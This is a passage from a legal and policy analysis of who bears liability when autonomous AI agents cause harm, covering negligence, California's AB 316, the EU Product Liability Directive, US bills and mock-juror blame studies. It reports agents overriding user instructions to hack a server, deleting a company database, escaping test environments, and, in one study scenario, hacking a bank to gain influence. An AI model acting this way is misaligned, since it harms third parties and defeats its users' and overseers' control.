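To succeed in negligence, Z and its customers must first show that someone owed them a duty of care. IMDA reports general agreement that carelessness by any of the firms could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. But Singapore law also requires a sufficiently close relationship, and Y had none with Z. A duty to everyone the agent might reach could amount to a duty to the whole world. The counterargument is that these firms want people to use their products on a huge scale and already issue updates to keep them safe.

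The next step is to ask what each party controlled and whether it used that control reasonably:

- **The model developer** could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell other firms where that training was unreliable.
- **The supplier of the browser tool** had a tool that worked as intended. The doubt is whether it should have blocked the steps that led to the hack.
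- **Y** could test how well the agent followed instructions and give users a way to approve its actions.
- **Alice** could set limits and watch what the agent did.
- **Z** could protect its servers, and the case assumes that it met the industry standard.

The group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". By that standard, she did rather well. Requiring her to watch the screen at midnight would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, and the burden would grow with every task she gave it.

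The agent's recorded reasoning makes causation both easier and harder to prove. If the record is accurate, which is far from certain, the agent received Alice's instructions and overrode them, so a better-worded prompt would probably not have helped. Even with good evidence, a court would struggle to separate the effects of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt. It might also find that each party had taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would recover nothing in negligence.

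Strict liability would spare victims most of this. The group considered letting them claim against any of a defined set of firms, such as the developer, Y and a deployer if there was one. Those firms would then divide the cost among themselves, partly according to how much control each had. Dividing it could take years, so one firm, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm, might have to pay the victims first.

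Some members feared that firms would leave the market rather than accept open-ended liability, and that users would become careless. They also objected that a firm that tested its agent would be no better off than one that did not. This last objection is weak, because the firm that tests should have fewer accidents to pay for. The concern about open-ended liability is more serious because, although a virus or a burst reservoir can also do unlimited damage, a general-purpose agent can do many more kinds of damage.

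The group discussed capping damages, covering only high-risk uses, or limiting liability to losses suffered by people within one or two steps of the agent. Suppose Z, which is one step away, loses $40,000 and 300 of its customers lose $1,000 each. If liability covers only people one step away, the firms owe Z $40,000 and the customers bear their own $300,000 in losses. Excluding the customers would make insurance easier to price, but they had the least chance to protect themselves.

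### Whether unpredictability is foreseeable

The group disagreed most about whether anyone could have foreseen what Alice's agent did. One view relied on the rule that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. A firm whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent might lose people money. The leading case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which an eight-year-old knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and an explosion burned him badly. The workmen who left the lamp there should have expected burns, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

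This works less well as agents become more general, since they may cause types of harm that nobody considered. Lawyers can also disagree about what counts as a type of harm. Abungu (2026) expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular failure. Z's lawyer would say it is obvious that an agent with internet access might damage someone's computer system, while Y's lawyer would say that nobody expects an assistant that books yoga classes to commit a burglary.

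Other members answered that developers, deployers and users know that agents behave unpredictably, so they have foreseen the risk and accepted it. On this view, granting more autonomy means accepting more of the risk. Critics in the group replied that foreseeability would remain a problem unless the type of harm was defined.

The critics have the stronger general argument. If knowing that something might go wrong were enough to make it foreseeable, foreseeability would hardly limit liability, and Alice would be as exposed as the developer. But the case for foreseeability is much stronger once people know about a particular kind of failure. IMDA published its paper in May 2026, before the break-ins by escaped models that summer. A developer would now find it harder to claim that it could not have imagined a model hacking past an obstacle.

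The English statement may favour Y slightly more than Singapore's rule on types of harm does, because the English exception refers to unforeseeable kinds of *act*. Losing a customer's data is a familiar harm, but it is much stranger for a personal assistant to hack into a cloud provider. However, the two tests apply at different stages of a negligence claim, and *Hughes* is an authority in both countries.

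### California removes one defence

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI may not assert that it caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46).

Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also point to the comparative fault of other people or organisations. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify how it affected other defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

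If PocketOS sued Anysphere in California, the statute would bar Anysphere from arguing in its defense that the agent deleted the database by itself. Anysphere could still argue that PocketOS had exposed the token, that Railway should have delayed the deletion, or that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to do this. The last argument is close to the one the statute forbids, because the same evidence will often support both.

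The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways developers and deployers can't foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The statute prevents defendants from appealing to a system's autonomy without explanation, but it doesn't change those rules.

AB 316 may matter more when a jury divides fault by percentage. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent, the victim would lose 40% of those damages, because the agent has no money to pay them. AB 316 probably prevents juries from assigning fault to the agent. It therefore does some of what supporters of bans on AI personhood want, though it does not address personhood.

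The bill's sponsor, Maggy Krell, was concerned with chatbots as well as agents. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), she cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm. Legal claims over such harm often depend on causation, which the statute does not settle.

### Europe keeps product liability and drops the fault rules

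The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Judges applying this test must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. A manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise later from updates it controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. This rule suits AI agents because the developer of a hosted model can change its behaviour long after a customer starts using it.

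The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. This rule is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

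A manufacturer can usually also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could become important when an AI agent behaves unexpectedly, though it gets harder to use each time researchers publish an example of that behaviour.

The directive's largest gap for AI agents is in the kinds of loss it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used professionally. Companies cannot claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss. PocketOS would get nothing for its database, and neither would the customer who could not collect a car. In the Singapore case, Z could not claim because it is a company, and its customers' losses were mostly financial.

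The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's proven carelessness had caused what the AI system did. The proposal covered deployers as well as makers, and it could have helped victims recover financial losses where national law already allowed such claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim who wants to sue a careless deployer must therefore rely on national law.

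### Washington's answer to agents that break in

The American government holds that existing law is enough. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, applied this to agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that businesses cannot give up responsibility when an agent they use goes wrong. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that Ferguson also thought companies described agents in human terms partly to shield themselves. He said nobody asks "what do we do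 about the tool?" when a tool does what somebody told it to do.

That comparison is convincing for an agent that follows instructions, but Alice's agent broke hers. The FTC could still use its main power, over unfair and deceptive practices, against a company that advertised safeguards that did not work, because the agency does not have to prove that the company intended harm. Private victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they would need another claim to get compensation.

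Ferguson's remarks also look like a change of emphasis. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, for other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025. His positions are consistent if misuse by a customer differs from harm that an agent does by itself, which is roughly the British taskforce's distinction. By the end of September 2026, the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over incidents in which agents left their test environments.

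At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that the federal hacking law's intent requirement makes it poorly suited to agents. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, called for new rules, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

Three proposals in Congress would change the law in different ways:

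- **The AI LEAD Act.** Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced this bill in September 2025. AI Standard of Care's *AI product liability* describes a definition of "covered products" wide enough to include almost any commercial AI system. That would settle whether an agent is a product or a service, however autonomous it became. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not seem to have had a vote.
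- **The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Hawley and Chris Murphy announced this bill around the time of the hearing. It would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Stanciuc describes the developer's liability as depending on a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.
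- **The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would close the gap left by the intent requirement. A developer that had set reasonable limits could presumably still avoid liability under that bill, but Trahan's draft would hold that developer liable. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

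### What changes as autonomy rises

None of these measures sets levels of autonomy or transfers liability at a fixed point, as Britain's law on self-driving vehicles does.

| Measure | Status | Effect of greater autonomy | Who bears the loss if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK legal statement | Not binding | Seldom breaks the chain of causation, but may make a duty of care harder to prove | Usually the victim |
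| Singapore paper | For discussion | Disputed: the harm may be harder to foresee, or the firms may have accepted the risk | Left open |
| AB 316 | In force | No longer a defence by itself | Usually the victim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 | The maker answers for later learning and for updates it controls | The maker, if a defect caused a covered type of harm that it could have discovered |
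| FTC chairman's remarks | Enforcement policy | None, because the agent is a tool | The victim, unless another law helps |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | More hacking ability would call for stronger limits | Probably the victim |
| CLAIM Act | Draft bill | Developers would be liable at any level | The developer |

These measures differ more in the last column than in how they treat autonomy. Refusing to accept autonomy as an excuse helps a victim who can find a careless firm behind the agent, but it does little for Z if the developer, Y and Alice were all careful. Of the measures in the table, only the European directive and Trahan's draft would clearly make somebody pay without proof of carelessness, and the directive does not cover Z's kind of loss.

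Greater autonomy also makes records more important under several of these measures. A person who approves each step can later tell a court what happened, but when an agent works alone, the log may be the only evidence of what it did. English judges may hold missing records against a defendant, and European judges may presume a defect if a manufacturer withholds evidence. Ferguson likewise said that audit trails "tell the real story". A firm that stops supervising its agent and keeps no log may be unable to show that it was careful, even if it was.

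## Experiments on how people assign blame to AI and its users

In many American lawsuits, jurors with no training in law or software would interpret an agent's log. Jurors decide whether a company took reasonable care, and they often divide the fault by percentage, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and George McGee. Companies settle cases partly based on what they think a jury would do. Lawmakers also respond to voters, so ordinary people's views about blame can affect statutes as well as verdicts.

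People's views on blame do not settle what the law should be. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) argues that lawmakers should know what the public thinks but should not simply copy it, because public opinion can be biased. Also, much of liability law, including employers' liability, does not depend on blame.

### Early studies of cars and bail

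Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In the first of three studies, 786 Americans read about fatal accidents and rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020.

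In one story, the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. People gave nearly the same rating to a human who did this (87) as to a machine (84). In the other story, the main driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. The ratings for humans and machines differed more in that story.

| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
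|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a car's machine 10 to 15 points less when it shared control with a human, even though the machine behaved identically in every car. The effect disappeared in their third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. They worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers after accidents involving shared control, and thought safety regulation might have to compensate.

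McGee's crash resembles the row in which a machine drives and a human fails to step in. The jury put most of the fault on him, which is consistent with this research. But one verdict cannot show that Tesla's 33% was too low, and the jury was hardly lenient with the company, since it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared how much responsibility people assign to AI systems and to humans when either one advises on bail or decides it. The two experiments, with 200 people each, used details of real defendants in Florida and asked about eight kinds of responsibility. People blamed the AI about as much as a human and were about as likely to say it should compensate those harmed. However, they were much less willing to say that the AI had the task or the authority to protect a defendant's rights.

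The participants in effect blamed the AI for failing in a duty they did not think it really had. That would make little sense in negligence law, where a defendant must owe a duty before it can be careless.

### Doctors who overrule an AI

Most mock-juror research on AI concerns doctors. A doctor who receives an AI system's advice is in a similar position to someone who checks an agent's proposed action and can reject it.

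Legal scholars had warned that doctors would avoid unusual treatments recommended by AI, for fear of being sued if the patient was harmed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether this fear was justified, using 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and added German adults and doctors. It included doctors because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

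Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. An AI had recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German doctors |
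|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated doctors who accepted a standard recommendation as more reasonable than doctors who rejected one. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated doctors who followed it about as reasonable as doctors who gave the standard dose instead. The AI's recommendation seems to have roughly offset the departure from normal practice, so the scholars' fear looks exaggerated, at least for this kind of case.

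People judge radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised study of more than 1,300 people that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published that year. In one of the study's two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

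Telling some participants how often the AI was wrong when it reported a scan as clear helped the radiologist. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

A follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked but kept the same wrong conclusion. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a trade publication, notes that nobody knows whether a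 second reading would help when the AI misses the problem.

Judging by these studies, an employee who reviews an agent's work and overrules a correct warning may look worse in court than one who never had a warning. Reviewers therefore have a reason to agree with the agent even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, expects this pressure to lead to unnecessary tests for patients. Independent review also seems to impress jurors, which could give companies another reason to add token reviews.

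### Blame when an agent acts more independently

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most direct test of autonomy. British and American participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. At low autonomy, the user told the AI to make money by hacking the bank. At medium autonomy, the user asked it only to make money quickly, and the AI chose to hack. At high autonomy, the AI also chose the goal, in order to gain more influence over society. Participants rated each party's blame separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

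| Autonomy | Was the developer in the story? | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 87 | 47 | Not rated |
| Medium | No | 50 | 74 | Not rated |
| High | No | 49 | 73 | Not rated |
| Low | Yes | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium | Yes | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Between low and medium autonomy, the AI's blame rose by 26 points and the user's fell by 37. This change may have less to do with autonomy than it appears, because the user had ordered a crime at low autonomy but not at medium autonomy. Between medium and high autonomy, where the user was innocent both times, blame for the AI and the user changed little.

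The developer's blame did not fall as the AI became more autonomous. But the developer's fault also differed between the two stories. In the low-autonomy story, the developer knew from testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks and released it anyway, while in the medium-autonomy story it had not tested the AI enough. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of autonomy on the developer's blame, though they give developers little reason to hope that an agent's autonomy will protect them.

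Participants blamed users less when the story named more contributors. At medium autonomy, adding the developer reduced the user's score from 50 to 36, even though this version said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, and the user's score fell to 28. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they didn't have to blame one party less to blame another more. A defence lawyer might try to reduce a user's blame by describing the whole supply chain in detail.

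People still judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. An AI that decided to hack the bank after a man asked it for money scored 74, while a man who made the same choice after an AI asked him for money scored 94.

Lima and colleagues compared supervised and autonomous agents in their survey on punishment, which had 3,315 American participants. In the survey's stories, an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm in medicine or war. Participants held autonomous agents slightly more responsible than supervised ones. They blamed an AI's supervisor less when the AI was autonomous, but blamed others, such as the manufacturer, more. When a human agent worked autonomously, they blamed both the employer and the supervisor less.

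This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether people think of an AI agent as an employee. People seem to treat the two differently, since a human employee's independence reduces the employer's blame, while an AI's independence increases its maker's. That would fit the view that a maker is responsible for an agent's tendencies in a way that an employer is not responsible for a worker's. None of the experiments compares an AI agent with a child, though Carro and Lagnado suggest minors as a comparison for future research.

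Evidence is mixed on whether people blame AI because it seems to have a mind. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and the human less. Lima and colleagues found only marginal differences between robots and AI programs without a body. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked mock jurors how far the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. The jurors' answers were at most weakly related to how much fault they assigned to an AI.

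### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

The amount a victim can collect depends partly on how jurors reassign the AI's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two of four cases each. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that supplied it. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

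About 36% of participants had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The three participants below first assigned the same percentages of fault in a case about a leaked manuscript but ended up with different ones. The last column is based on a $100,000 loss to the victim, with the company and the user each paying only their own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim can collect |
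|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | $90,000 |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | None | $88,000 |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | None | $75,000 |

The third participant's change left the victim no better off than if the AI had kept its 15% of the blame and never paid. California's AB 316 probably stops juries from assigning fault to an agent, but this helps a victim only if jurors move the agent's share to someone who can pay. Changes like the third participant's could therefore weaken the law.

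Participants assigned fault to the AI in 97 of the analysed answers. In 73% of these, at least part of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people like the second participant, who raised everyone else's share roughly in proportion, as American courts often do when one party cannot pay. The figure was 27% by a stricter measure that accounts for such scaling. No comparison group divided the fault twice without removing the AI, so some participants may simply have changed their minds.

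One of the four cases resembles the PocketOS deletion. An AI deleted business data without checking with anyone, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI, they put an average of 41% on the victim, so PocketOS could expect a jury to scrutinize its three-month-old backup. When the AI was still an option, one participant put 65% of the fault on it and none on its supplier, reasoning that the supplier "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

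If the law treated the AI as the supplier's employee, the supplier would bear the AI's share of the fault instead of the victim or the user. Under American law, an employer takes on its employee's whole share. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%.

Nguyen and colleagues instead prefer letting victims collect all their damages from any careless supplier or user. This helps when the user has no money, but not when jurors move the AI's share to the victim. One objection is that jurors might invent some fault by a wealthy company so that the victim gets paid. When the researchers explained rules of this kind and showed the effect on damages, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned of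 the threshold. Most participants did not bend the facts, though some may have, such as one who lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's claim.

### Wanting to punish an AI without expecting it to work

Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey on punishment wanted to punish AI systems and robots to a moderate degree, with an average rating of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for humans who did the same things. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average.

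The same participants mostly doubted that punishment would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged −0.75 on whether it would deter the machine and −0.89 on whether it would satisfy the demand for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, averaging −0.96. A smaller sample of 244 people, which matched the American population more closely, showed the same pattern.

The results do not fit well with the charitable explanation that people use "punish" to mean "correct". Participants did think that an AI could learn from its mistakes (0.55), but those who believed this most strongly were no keener on punishment than anyone else. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines did want more of it.

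Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research on punishing AI and found that little exists. They describe an older experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the share of a computer program that had cheated them, and later recognised that money meant nothing to the program. They worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain angry whatever the court does, because victims may feel that the developer is the wrong party to punish and that deleting a program isn't punishment.

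This desire for punishment is a weak argument for giving AI agents legal status. The people who want to punish machines mostly oppose giving them the assets they would need to pay a money judgment. They also want to punish the people and companies behind the machines, which courts can already do.

### How far mock jurors resemble real ones

The experiments leave out much of what happens in a trial. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what each party had done, but in a real lawsuit the parties might spend weeks arguing over whether the user's instruction or the developer's training caused the hack. People may also assign blame differently when they read a paragraph about a brain bleed than when the patient is sitting in front of them. Researchers still have good reasons to use invented cases, since most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years.

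Most participants were also people who answer online surveys, often quickly and for small payments. Tacconelli and colleagues started with 2,291 American adults and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks or not finishing. Such exclusions make the answers more reliable, but the people who remain may be more careful than an average juror.

Mock jurors in these studies also decided alone, without deliberating. If 36% of people are inclined to blame an AI, a jury of 12 would include about four such people on average. The other eight might talk them out of it, or the four might persuade the rest that the company was hardly involved. Telling people about error rates affected their judgments, which suggests that a judge's instructions could too.

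Attitudes may change as people get used to agents. The American results on chemotherapy advice in 2023 were similar to those in the earlier study by Tobia and colleagues, which suggests that attitudes are somewhat stable. But people are more familiar with software that advises doctors than with software that acts alone for hours. Lima and colleagues published their survey on punishment a year before ChatGPT came out, when few participants could have delegated a task to an AI agent or had one go wrong.
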